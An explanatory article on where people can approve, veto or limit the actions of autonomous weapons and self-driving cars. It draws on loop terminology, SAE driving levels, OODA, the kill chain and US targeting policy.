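# Human decision points in autonomous systems: from lethal targeting to road vehicles

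## What counts as a human decision point

A human decision point is a moment in an automated sequence when a person can choose to permit, stop or change what happens next. The idea applies to any automated process, but it matters most where machines act fast and can kill. Missile defences that shoot down rockets, drones that track and strike vehicles, and cars that steer themselves through city traffic all carry out long series of detections, calculations and movements while nobody touches the controls. People can intervene only at certain moments, so how much control they have depends on when those moments occur and what they can really do then.

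### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

People can approve an action, in which case the machine prepares it and waits until someone agrees. They can veto an action that the machine has started or is about to take. Or they can decide beforehand where, when and against what the machine may act, and then leave it to run within those limits.

Approval and veto differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Without a response from the officer, a strike that needs approval does not take place, whereas a strike the officer can only veto goes ahead. The two are easy to confuse because the screen, the button and the officer may look exactly the same.

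Limits set in advance look less like decisions, since the person who set them may not be watching when the machine acts, but they control much of what it does. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires weapons with autonomous functions to complete their engagements within a timeframe and area that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must break off or get further input from the operator. Cars have a similar limit called the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that engineers built the driving system for. In both fields, reaching a limit can create a new decision point. The operator has to choose again when a weapon reaches the edge of its permitted time or area, and some cars alert the driver to take over when they near the edge of their domain.

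Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) draw a similar distinction in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, which compares US weapons and vehicle policy. Direct control is intervention by a person during operation, which they call "finger on the button" for weapons and "hands on the wheel" for cars. Indirect control, or control by design, comes earlier, through testing, legal review and built-in restrictions. Indirect control is broader than limit-setting because it includes everything that makes a machine predictable. A decision point requires a person's choice about what the machine may do, so an engineer's bug fix doesn't count, even though it affects what a weapon later does.

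### In, on and out of the loop

The more familiar vocabulary places the person relative to a "loop", a repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The best-known version is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide and act). The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, defined three positions in a presentation to United Nations weapons talks (CNAS, 2015). A human is in the loop when the machine stops and waits for a person to act before it continues, on the loop when the machine does not wait but the person can intervene to stop it, and out of the loop when the machine acts and the person cannot intervene.

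The Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril, shows what "in the loop" means for a weapon. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has identified a potential target, an operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. *J3016* (2021), the vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering body SAE International, gives an example for vehicles. A driverless car stops because it detects an object in its lane that seems too big to drive over. A person elsewhere looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed.

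The standard weapon example of a human "on the loop" is a defensive system that fires at incoming rockets and missiles by itself while an operator watches, ready to shut it off. CNAS reported that at least 30 countries had such systems by 2015. The equivalent on the road is a driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a gap to the car ahead. If the driver notices the gap closing in a curve, they brake.

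Weapons with a human out of the loop are harder to document. One candidate is the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025 as autonomous. Just Security relays reports that it can find, select and strike targets without an operator, even where jamming cuts its radio link. On the road, riders in a driverless campus shuttle have no role in operating it, so they can't decide whether it brakes for a pedestrian. SAE International allows for such vehicles to have no steering wheel or brake pedal.

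These labels describe a person's role in one task, so it is a mistake to apply them to a whole machine. A driverless car may have a human out of the loop for emergency braking and in the loop for deciding what to do about an unidentified bag. CNAS made the same point with a homing missile that nobody can call back once it leaves the aircraft. A person chose the target, so the human is in the loop for target selection but out of it for steering. The label can also change while the hardware stays the same. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator on the loop, but according to its chief executive, crews used it with an operator in the loop.

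The phrase "a human is in the loop" means little until someone specifies which loop. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI ethics, warns that "loop" can cover anything from high-level strategy to split-second operation. The phrase still appears in nuclear policy. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, notes that the White House forbids agencies to use AI intended to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Without the word "informing", the rule would allow a president to keep the final choice while machines supplied everything the president knew.

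Scholars also differ on what "in the loop" means. In their final typology, Firlej and Taeihagh reserve the term for constant physical control, such as ordinary driving, while CNAS requires only that the machine stops and waits. The CNAS sense is more useful for finding decision points, because a person who does the whole task by hand has no automated sequence to interrupt.

The Pentagon defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets with no further input from its operator. This definition covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that American diplomats said in 2016 was deliberately flexible. It does not require a human in the loop for every attack, though people often assume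 it does. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

### The levels of driving automation

The car industry divides the work between person and machine on a six-step scale. The September 2026 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has new plain-language descriptions, which amount to this:

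- **Level 0:** The person does all the driving, though emergency braking or a warning may help for a moment.
- **Level 1:** The system supports either steering or speed, and the driver supervises it continually and does the rest.
- **Level 2:** The system supports both steering and speed, and the driver still supervises continually and steps in when needed.
- **Level 3:** The system does all the driving under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction.
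- **Level 4:** The system does all the driving under defined conditions and deals with its own failures, so safety never depends on a person taking over.
- **Level 5:** The system can drive in all conditions in which humans can drive, and needs no human driver.

Systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, uses the robotaxi company Waymo as the current example of Level 4. Strictly, a level describes the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 3 in a motorway jam and at Level 0 on the way home.

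Level 3 doesn't fit the loop vocabulary well. "On the loop" overstates the person's role, because they don't have to supervise. "Out of the loop" is also wrong, because the system relies on them to respond to its alert, known as a takeover request. The scale records the role that the design assigns to each party, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver, as SAE International points out, "even while they are neglecting it".

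### How a target becomes an attack

The kill chain is the military sequence of finding a target, attacking it and assessing the result, and several people usually share the decisions in it. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) describes an air strike on a fixed target that planners picked in advance. Lawyers, staff officers and commanders examine the target and authorize the strike. The pilot, who did not choose the target, depends on sensor pods and computers to find it, then releases a weapon that computers guide in. If a new threat appears during the flight, the pilot may have to make the whole decision alone and very quickly. If the strike supports troops on the ground, a controller with those troops may hold the main responsibility. There can therefore be several correct answers to the question of who decided, even when the weapon selects nothing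 by itself.

### Authority, information and time

Horowitz and Scharre take an example from critics of autonomous weapons in which a person sits in a room and presses a button every time a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon. By the CNAS definition, the human is in the loop because the weapon doesn't fire without the press. But few people would call this control, since the person knows nothing about the target and makes no judgment.

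The missing element is usually called meaningful human control, a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Article 36 required adequate information about the target and the attack, a positive action by a person to start it, and accountability for the outcome. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on autonomous weapons, asked for more: full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a means to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

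Horowitz and Scharre objected that most warfare in history would have failed this stricter standard. Commanders have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and a stone cannot be recalled once it leaves a sling. Their own version requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions, that they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful, and that design, testing and training give them effective control of the weapon.

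The newest account comes from the US National Defense University. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, define meaningful involvement as the sustained ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override" what a system produces, either at the moment of decision or earlier through its design. Their main worry is that people can keep formal authority while losing the substance of it. Software ranks and filters the options before a person sees them, and Annett and Giordano argue that the pace of operations then leaves less time to reflect. (They argue this from general reasoning, without data.)

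Together, these accounts suggest that a person at a decision point needs authority to change the outcome, information good enough to judge by, and enough time to use both. A step that lacks any of the three is not a human decision point, even if it is formally designated as one.

Horowitz and Scharre leave time off their list because a fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire, and they still count that as meaningful control. This is a good argument against a fixed minimum number of seconds, but it doesn't show that time is irrelevant, since a newcomer facing a vague question needs longer than a trained pilot facing a narrow one. Firlej and Taeihagh pose the hard case with two imaginary weapons that pick their own targets. Nobody can override Weapon A, while a person can override Weapon B but has very little time to do it. They leave open whether a human controls Weapon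 B. By the three-part test, a human does only if that person can grasp the situation and act before the chance to override it passes.

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false. Leins, in *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, doubts that anyone on the loop of an active system could pause, question and stop it as Petrov did. This seems too sweeping. A missile defence operator who has no chance to stop the first mistaken shot may still have time to shut the system down before the third. The veto can therefore be valuable over a run of engagements even when it comes too late for a single one.

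Applying the test to moments rather than to whole weapons also makes the argument about slings much less contentious. There is no decision point while the stone is in flight, but there is one just before the throw, so the relevant question is what the thrower knew then. Limits set beforehand have a different weakness. The person who sets them usually has authority and plenty of time, but must rely on a forecast of conditions that the machine may not meet until much later.

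### Why compare weapons with cars

Both fields leave fast action to machines and keep people as a safeguard, which raises the question of whether the safeguard works. But their official policies moved in opposite directions. In documents from 2012 to 2018, Firlej and Taeihagh found the Pentagon insisting on human judgment while the US Department of Transportation was dropping the assumption that a driver is human. They attribute the difference in public debate to fear of autonomous weapons and hope for autonomous vehicles.

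The purposes of weapons and cars justify the difference better than mood does. A weapon is built to cause harm, so its system can register both a lawful strike and a terrible mistake as a hit on the intended target. Telling them apart may require someone to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage, which is a moral judgment as well as a legal one. A car is built to carry people without harming anyone, so almost any collision counts as a failure.

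A weapon also faces an enemy who can attack each part of the test. The enemy can corrupt the information with false data, jam the link through which a person would exercise authority, or launch so many missiles that there is too little time to decide. The Pentagon therefore requires confidence that its systems will work against "adaptive adversaries". Other road users make mistakes and break rules, but most want to avoid a crash as much as the car's occupants do.

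Cars also have the advantage that they can often stop. When a driving system cannot continue, it seeks a stable, stopped state that SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. Even a brief stop can help a person decide. The remote assistant has time to study the empty bag because the car is standing still in front of it, whereas a crew under rocket attack cannot pause the attack to gain time. Military decisions are not always more urgent, though. A strike on a fixed building can often wait a day, while a driver at motorway speed with a stopped lorry ahead has as little time as almost anyone in the military.

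## How decision-cycle models locate the human decision

Analysts usually look for the moments when a person can still step in by dividing an automated sequence into stages and asking who or what performs each one. US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed the four stages of the OODA loop from his study of fighter combat. Air forces also use a list of steps for attacking a target, and engineers who study automation have another for dividing work between people and machines. The choice of model affects which decisions analysts find, because a decision that is easy to see in one model can be hidden within a stage of another.

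### Boyd's diagram

Boyd's own drawing of the OODA loop, made late in his life, has many more arrows than the circle of four boxes most people know. Chet Richards, who turned the pencil draft into a computer graphic in 1995, recounts its history in *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), a post on the strategy blog Slightly East of New. Boyd had talked about OODA loops since the late 1970s, mostly in phrases like "operating inside their OODA loops", but he didn't put a definition on paper until his last presentation, finished in January 1996. Richards thinks that if Boyd had simply meant four steps in order, he would have had nothing to explain beyond the four words.

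Observation is the gathering of information from outside reports, unfolding events, and the effects of one's own earlier actions. In *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, Blaha points out that this stage receives feedback from all the others, so what people notice depends partly on what they are already trying to do.

Orientation means making sense of that information, and Boyd considered it the most important stage. He identified five connected elements within it: genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and analysis and synthesis. A radar operator starts a shift with the first three, and the previous experiences might include years of drills and a recent false alarm. The other two change from minute to minute. Johnson (2022) argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* that observations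 mean little without the context that orientation supplies.

Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* also labels the last two boxes, decision and action, "hypothesis" and "test". A person acts on a best guess about the situation, and the result shows whether the guess was good. They can also wait and look again. The wording is troubling when applied to weapons, because acting on a wrong hypothesis about who is inside a building can kill people before anyone learns that it was wrong.

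### Acting without an explicit decision

Two arrows in Boyd's OODA loop diagram bypass the decision box. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes them as running from orientation directly to observation and to action. Boyd called them "implicit guidance and control". For example, when a ball rolls into the street, an experienced driver brakes without comparing options and looks at the gap between the parked cars, where a child might follow the ball. Both responses come directly from the driver's understanding of the scene.

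Boyd encouraged this. He wanted people to build what he called an implicit repertoire, a stock of practices familiar enough to use without deliberation. According to Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Really Real OODA Loop* (2012), his advice for fighting a thinking opponent was to rely on the implicit link as much as possible. A repertoire gets people from observation to action very efficiently, but it also makes them predictable, according to *OODA Loops in Cyberspace*.

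The implicit links seriously complicate the search for a single human decision, because a person acting on a trained response may never pass through the decision box, which is the obvious place to look. Suppose a crew member fires at every radar track the display marks as hostile, because drills have made that response automatic. On paper, the crew member decides at the firing button, but the software that marked the track and the officers who designed the drill have already settled most of the outcome.

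The button is still a decision point, because the crew member can hold fire. But they'll do so only if they see something odd enough, early enough, to break the habit of pressing it. So an analyst has to look further back, at what the crew learned to expect and what the display didn't show.

Boyd's advice is also in tension with the usual accounts of meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre asked for informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons, while Boyd wanted fighters to act on intuition as much as possible. The two demands are easier to reconcile if they apply to different acts. A pilot has good reason to dodge a missile by reflex, but choosing whom to kill by reflex is much harder to defend.

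### The kill chain

The kill chain divides an attack into six steps. In "find", people or sensors detect something that may be a target. In "fix", they establish what it is and exactly where it is. In "track", they follow it so as not to lose it. In "target", they choose a weapon and obtain permission to use it. In "engage", they attack, and in "assess", they check the result and consider whether to attack again.

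In Boyd's terms, finding and tracking are mostly observation, engaging is action, and assessing is observation after the event. Orientation has no step of its own. For example, someone has to judge whether the tube on a man's shoulder is a rocket launcher or a length of pipe. That judgment officially belongs to the "fix" step, but an analyst or a program already made a rough version of it in "find" by picking him out for a closer look. An outsider would look for the human decision in the later "target" step, where someone gives formal permission, but that person may be relying on an earlier mistake without knowing it.

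A single step can also contain several tasks. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that a machine in the "find" step might gather intelligence, assess it, flag people or objects as hostile, or do any combination of these. They are much less worried by a machine that tracks a target a person has identified than by one that finds a target for a person to track. In the second case, the machine has already chosen the target when the person takes over. Counting human tasks would miss this difference, because each arrangement gives one task to the machine and one to the person.

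### Grading each function separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, provided a measure of how much of a stage the machine performs, which both OODA and the kill chain lack. They separated four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out) and allowed each its own level of automation.

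For the selection of decisions they used a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. The levels in the middle correspond to familiar kinds of human control:

- **Level 4:** The computer suggests one option.
- **Level 5:** The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- **Level 6:** The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
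- **Level 7:** The computer acts and then informs the person.

The line between approval and veto therefore falls between levels 5 and 6. (These numbers have nothing to do with the SAE levels for cars.)

The four functions resemble the OODA stages, but grading each one separately shows differences in automation that the phrase "human in the loop" hides. For example, a decision-support system that collects surveillance data, ranks possible targets and leaves every final choice to an officer has a high level of automation in acquiring and analysing information but a low level in selecting the decision. A description that covers only the final choice would make the system sound almost manual. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In this example, the officer now judges a machine's ranking of targets instead of raw reports.

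### Three layers of driving

Drivers make decisions at three levels, often at the same time. Strategic tasks are deciding whether to make a trip, where to go and which route to take. Tactical tasks are manoeuvres such as overtaking, changing lanes and choosing a speed to suit the traffic. Operational tasks are the small, quick corrections to steering, brakes and accelerator that keep the car in its lane or avoid a sudden obstacle.

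SAE International's definition of the driving task includes tactical and operational tasks but not strategic ones, so even a Level 5 car would need someone to give it a destination.

Each layer has its own loop, and the loops run at different speeds. Boyd described a similar pattern in armies, writing in a passage Johnson quotes that the faster rhythm of lower levels "must work within the larger and slower rhythm" of the higher ones. On the road, a lane change takes several seconds and contains dozens of steering corrections, most of them implicit. A person can lose control of one layer and keep it in another, as when passengers in a driverless taxi choose the destination and leave the rest to the car.

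### Five systems, stage by stage

The table below applies Boyd's stages to five systems. Listing software under "Decide" means only that a program selects an action. This usage is compatible with Lundgren and Wood's position that machines execute processes and never make decisions in the moral or legal sense.

| System | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act | Where a person can still change the outcome |
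|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Radar and other sensors | Software sorts tracks into threats and non-threats | Software selects a track and a moment to fire | Gun or missile launcher | The crew choose the mode and its settings beforehand, and can halt firing while it runs |
| Planned air strike on a fixed target | Surveillance sensors and analysts, later the pilot | Analysts, lawyers and staff officers | A commander authorizes the strike, and the pilot decides to release the weapon | The pilot releases the weapon, and computers guide it | During planning, at authorization and up to release; afterwards only if the weapon can receive an abort command |
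| Level 2 car | The car's sensors and the driver | Software and the driver | Software selects steering and speed, and the driver can overrule it | The car, or the driver when stepping in | At any moment, by steering or braking |
| Level 3 car within its design conditions | The car's sensors | Software | Software | The car | The person switches the system on, can take back control, and must do so after a takeover request |
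| Driverless taxi | The car's sensors | Software, with a remote assistant for some unclear scenes | Software | The car | The passenger sets the destination, a remote assistant can advise, and the company decides where and when the taxis run |

The missile defence crew are on the loop, although no person appears in any of the four stages. They exercise their veto in a second loop, in which they watch both the sky and the weapon and judge whether the weapon is behaving properly. The four stages of the weapon's own cycle don't include this second loop, so filling in the last column requires asking separately who can interrupt the cycle.

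The air strike has the opposite problem, with too many people to assign to the stages of a single OODA loop. Each person goes through a complete loop, and one person's conclusion becomes the next person's observation. An analyst decides that a building is a command post, a lawyer receives that as a fact, and the commander receives a target that has passed legal review. All three can stop the strike, but the analyst may be the only one who has looked at the original images.

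In a Level 2 car, the driver and the software each run a complete decision loop at the same time. The driver has to watch both the road and how the car responds to it. A Level 3 car frees the driver from this monitoring but lets the driver's orientation lapse. After a takeover request, the driver must work out what is happening before choosing what to do. This handover is an example of traded control, in which the entire driving task passes from one party to the other. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate the merits of traded control and shared control, in which the person and the machine drive together.

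A person can change what the driverless taxi does without making the final selection. A remote assistant who identifies an object in the car's path as an empty bag contributes to orientation. The software still selects the movement, but the car will probably proceed once the software treats the object as a bag. If the assistant has misread the camera image, the car may drive into something solid.

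### Where to draw the loop

Whether a person is in the loop depends on where the loop's boundary is drawn. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a British discussion card for military AI projects, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. As with the homing missile that CNAS described, the pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance.

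Both descriptions are true, but it is more useful to note that the missile repeats part of the pilot's work. The pilot found and identified a target, and after launch the missile has to find that target again with its own sensor. If a different aircraft has entered the area by then, the missile could pick up the wrong one despite the pilot's careful identification. So the important question is which functions the machine performs after the person's last chance to intervene, and whether its results could differ from the person's.

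### Objections to OODA

Berndt Brehmer, who studied military command, thought Boyd's model left out too much to describe how command works. In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) list the missing parts: the commander's concept, planning, the criteria for stopping, and the delays in the system. They argue that without these parts, the model makes speed look like the aim. Brehmer's replacement, the dynamic OODA loop, makes each function of command explicit and includes the delays.

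Delays move decision points earlier. If an order to abort takes twenty seconds to reach a pilot, the commander's last chance to stop the strike comes at least twenty seconds before release. A plain OODA diagram doesn't show this gap because it puts the decision right next to the action. It also lacks stopping criteria, which are just as important for a weapon in automatic mode because someone has to decide when the threat is over and the permission to fire lapses.

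Brehmer also observed, according to *OODA Loops in Cyberspace*, that a diagram with so many feedback paths isn't a loop. That is a fair objection, though more to the name than to the content. In *Modernizing Our Cognitive Model*, the Canadian defence scientist David Bryant calls OODA outdated as a model of human thinking and proposes a cycle of critiquing, exploring, comparing and adapting. It centres on two mental pictures, one of the plan and one of the actual situation. Bryant's cycle seems closer to what a person supervising a machine has to do, which is largely to notice when events no longer match the plan.

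Daniels and Johnson object mainly to what militaries have done with the model. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that talk of "outpacing" an enemy's loop assumes that the enemy thinks as we do, and that a fast decision can be worse than a well-timed one. Daniels also doubts that a model of one-on-one air combat scales up to organizations where many people run loops at different speeds. To warn about speed, Daniels cites a 2020 RAND wargame in which machine decision-making led to quicker escalation and the machines struggled to respond to signals of de-escalation. Some of Daniels's remarks about the limits of AI image recognition may be out of date, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on them.

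Johnson finds the same preoccupation with speed in a 2022 Pentagon report on joint command and in articles by Chinese military researchers about automating the OODA loop. Johnson blames this on the simplified four-box version of the loop, which omits most of what Boyd included in orientation.

This defence of Boyd is only partly persuasive, because he did care about tempo. Simpson and colleagues read his theory as implying that, all else equal, whoever completes the loop faster wins. An armed force that measures success this way will tend to see every pause for human judgment as a delay to remove. It is therefore safer to use OODA to map the process and find its decision points than to set how fast the process should run.

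Slowing down has its own risks. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) point out that the environment can change during a single decision cycle, so a decision based on one early look may be wrong by the time anyone acts on it. A slow decision may also come too late to be useful. The paper is about contests over information and belief, but the problem is at least as plain in a physical attack. A commander may approve a strike on a parked lorry minutes before a school bus pulls up beside it. The approval was a real decision, but it is now out of date, so the strike needs another decision point close to release, with someone who can see the bus.

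Johnson's deeper objection is to the common proposal that machines make predictions and people make judgments, which in a stage-by-stage table would put software under "Orient" and a person under "Decide". Johnson expects that boundary to blur, because people under pressure defer to machines and because a prediction already shapes the choice that follows. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Johnson cites, argues that a system has power over people when it determines what information reaches them and doesn't disclose what it left out. Johnson asks how much more human agency a decision made under these conditions involves than one a machine makes alone.

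A person who can still refuse probably has more control in most cases, but how much more is a question for experiments, and Johnson's argument is theoretical. The objection does establish that we can infer little from seeing a person listed under "Decide" until we know who or what is listed under "Orient".

### Is there really a loop?

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticize the loop metaphor itself. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean using phrases like "human in the loop" to make an AI system sound safe without showing what the human does. They distinguish two senses of "loop" that people often confuse. Keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed, without expecting them to act. A control loop is a circuit in which sensors supply information, motors or other actuators receive instructions, and the sensors detect the result.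 Wilson and colleagues accept that a person can be in a control loop, for example when supervising a robot.

Critics of the term "loop" deny that decision systems form one. A program that helps decide on a loan or a medical referral draws on information from many places, and the outcome doesn't routinely go back to them. In these critics' view, calling this a loop reduces a complicated division of work to whether a person is in or out of it.

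The objection is much weaker for cars and missile defences, because both are control loops in the sense that Wilson and colleagues accept. A car brakes, its sensors register the lower speed, and the software adjusts the brakes again. A ship's radar shows whether the incoming missile is still there after the first shots.

Decision-support software for targeting may rank a building as a likely weapons store, and an officer may approve the strike, but the program gets no feedback on the result unless someone investigates and enters the findings. The kill chain includes an "assess" step, but this may confirm only that the bomb hit the building, not that the building held weapons. If nobody checks whether it did, there is no feedback on whether the ranking was right, and calling the officer "in the loop" wrongly suggests that mistakes will be noticed.

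### Describing functions one by one

Describing autonomy function by function avoids most of these problems. Lundgren and Wood's method works well here, although they were trying to define autonomous weapons, not to defend OODA. They start with a broad definition, close to the Pentagon's, and add details, including the level of autonomy and the functions in which the weapon has it. They suggest taking the functions from OODA or, for finer detail, from the kill chain.

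When the stages are used as a checklist in this way, they don't have to form a loop, so the objection from Wilson and colleagues mostly no longer applies. A checklist also doesn't imply that faster is better. Analysts can add entries for the delays and stopping criteria that Brehmer found missing, since Lundgren and Wood expect users to extend their scheme. They can also use the ten-level scale from Parasuraman and colleagues to record the level of autonomy, at least for the selection of decisions.

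A list doesn't resolve Johnson's worry about influence. It can record that software ranks the targets and a person chooses among them, but it can't show how often the person would have chosen differently without the ranking, or whether they have enough information and time to make a real choice. Wilson and colleagues end with practical questions that partly fill this gap: who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect.

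### From opponents to traffic

Boyd developed his theory for combat. In a passage that Blaha quotes, he wrote that the aim was to "enmesh the adversary in a world of uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion". Doing this to other road users would be dangerous, so the OODA loop may seem irrelevant to cars.

Blaha argues that the same model works for allies, with the purpose reversed. Getting inside a teammate's loop means predicting what will confuse them and preventing it. Drivers already do this with indicators and brake lights, which help others orient themselves before a manoeuvre begins. A trained repertoire is risky in combat because it is predictable, but in traffic that predictability makes everyone safer.

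Speed also has a different value on the road than in air combat. A fighter pilot gains an advantage by acting before the opponent can respond, but an automated car that brakes much faster than a human driver may avoid the obstacle in front and still be hit from behind, because the following driver has a slower decision loop. The car's software therefore has to allow for the reaction times of other road users, who don't know what it has detected.

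In a Level 3 car, the human and the software work as a team, and the software's takeover request enters the human's observe, orient, decide, act (OODA) loop at the observation stage. A driver who gets only an alarm knows that something is wrong but not what. If a display also shows the stopped lorry ahead, the driver has less orienting to do. OODA can help locate the driver's decision, but it doesn't cover traffic law, right of way or ordinary courtesy between road users, so the standard for judging that decision has to come from elsewhere.

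## Where people decide in the use of weapons

Depending on the weapon, a person may approve a single attack, a list of targets, or a period during which the machine fires by itself. What they approve is closely tied to how quickly the threat arrives and whether the weapon can still receive orders after launch. It also affects the information they have when deciding, which may be a photograph of a building, a symbol on a radar display, or only a map and a description of the enemy's tanks.

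### Air and missile defence

Before switching a missile defence system to automatic firing, the crew decide which area to defend and which kinds of radar track the software should treat as threats. After that, they don't approve individual shots, and the software fires unless someone stops it.

The crew mostly see tracks, which are symbols for objects the radar has detected, each with the software's classification. They can compare a track's speed, height and course with what they know about friendly flights, but they usually can't see the object itself. If the classification is wrong, the veto may not help much, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war.

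The crew can stop a particular shot until the interceptor leaves the launcher, or slightly longer if they can destroy it in flight. They can also shut the whole system down at any time.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules for this arrangement. It defines an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A crew who stop the system after one mistaken shot may therefore satisfy the definition, and the directive gives no figure for how much damage is unacceptable. This is looser than the word "supervised" suggests, but it's hard to see how a much stricter standard could work against a salvo of rockets, because some would get through while the crew were still approving shots at the others.

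### Strikes planned with Maven

The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system from the American company Palantir, helps officers find and choose targets. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), the US military was using it in every combatant command by March 2026. That month, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved to make it a program of record, a status that brings stable funding. In his memo, Feinberg presented AI-assisted decisions as central to linking the sensors that find targets with the forces that attack them.

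Officers using Maven see a digital map. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system as built for intelligence and targeting. It gives users a shared picture of what intelligence has found, but it was not built to plan missions, keep aircraft out of each other's way or direct thousands of drones.

Before a target appears on such a map, a person or program has judged that certain sensor data show a single object, that the object is of a certain kind, and that it is worth an officer's attention. The officer starts from these judgments and has to go back to the underlying images to question them.

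People approve a particular target at a known place, and usually several of them approve it in turn, as in the planned air strikes that Horowitz and Scharre described. The last chance to stop the strike comes when the pilot releases the weapon or the crew launch the missile, or later if the weapon can receive an abort command. If the target is a building, hours may pass between the first approval and the strike. In principle, this arrangement gives people more chances to intervene than the other two.

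The number of human decision points matters less if each person passes on what the last one accepted. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the US carried out precision strikes in Iran at a higher rate than ever before in its modern history. RUSI warns that when people and machines depend on each other but work at different speeds, there is a risk of "technology driving human decision-making rather than enabling it".

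Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reported in June 2026 that American commanders say AI supports the kill chain and does not control it. That distinction is clear at the extremes, but less so when software ranks targets for people to review. Suppose it ranks 400 possible targets and the staff have time to examine only the top 40. They accept or reject each of those, but nobody makes a decision about the other 360. Most of the 360 are no worse off, since a building that nobody considers won't be bombed. The ranking still has a large influence on who dies, because the staff will examine a doubtful target near the top but not a much clearer one near the bottom.

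In September 2026, months after a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Directive 3000.09 fits Maven badly. The directive covers only weapon systems, yet its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that cue possible targets to operators and prioritize selected targets. Maven does much the same work, but it is software separate from any missile. CSIS argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, and wants it to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

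The wider definition would probably change little for Maven while officers still approve each target. It would matter more if somebody removed that approval. Under the narrower definition, it's unclear whether removing it would trigger a weapons review at all, because the missiles fired would be the same.

### Weapons that search after launch

Some weapons are launched before they detect their target. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM missile has already identified the aircraft that the missile must find again. By contrast, a person who launches a drone may approve only an area and a list of targets, leaving the drone to circle until its software recognizes something on the list.

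The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by what the operator selected. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator chose the individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks. Choosing a type of target, such as "any tank of this model", doesn't count.

When a commander fires a missile at a tank column that a surveillance drone has just filmed, the use is semi-autonomous. It is autonomous if the commander sends the same missile to search twenty square kilometres for any tank of that model. The commander has seen the target in the first case, but in the second has only a description of it and a forecast of what else will be in the area.

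Even in the first case, control depends on a forecast. The directive classes homing weapons that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are within the sensor's search area when it switches on. It sets no minimum probability. If an ambulance drives into that area after launch, the missile may hit it even if the crew followed every procedure.

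A weapon's category depends on what it can do and on how the military intends to use it. These can differ, as they do for the Altius drone that Just Security described.

CSIS estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian mission with one small attack drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides whether to attack. While the radio link works, an operator can watch video from the drone and call off the attack in the final seconds. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the link, and most drones then crash or drift off course. If a drone can continue without the link, the operator's last chance to stop the attack ends when the link fails, and the operator may not know in advance when that will be.

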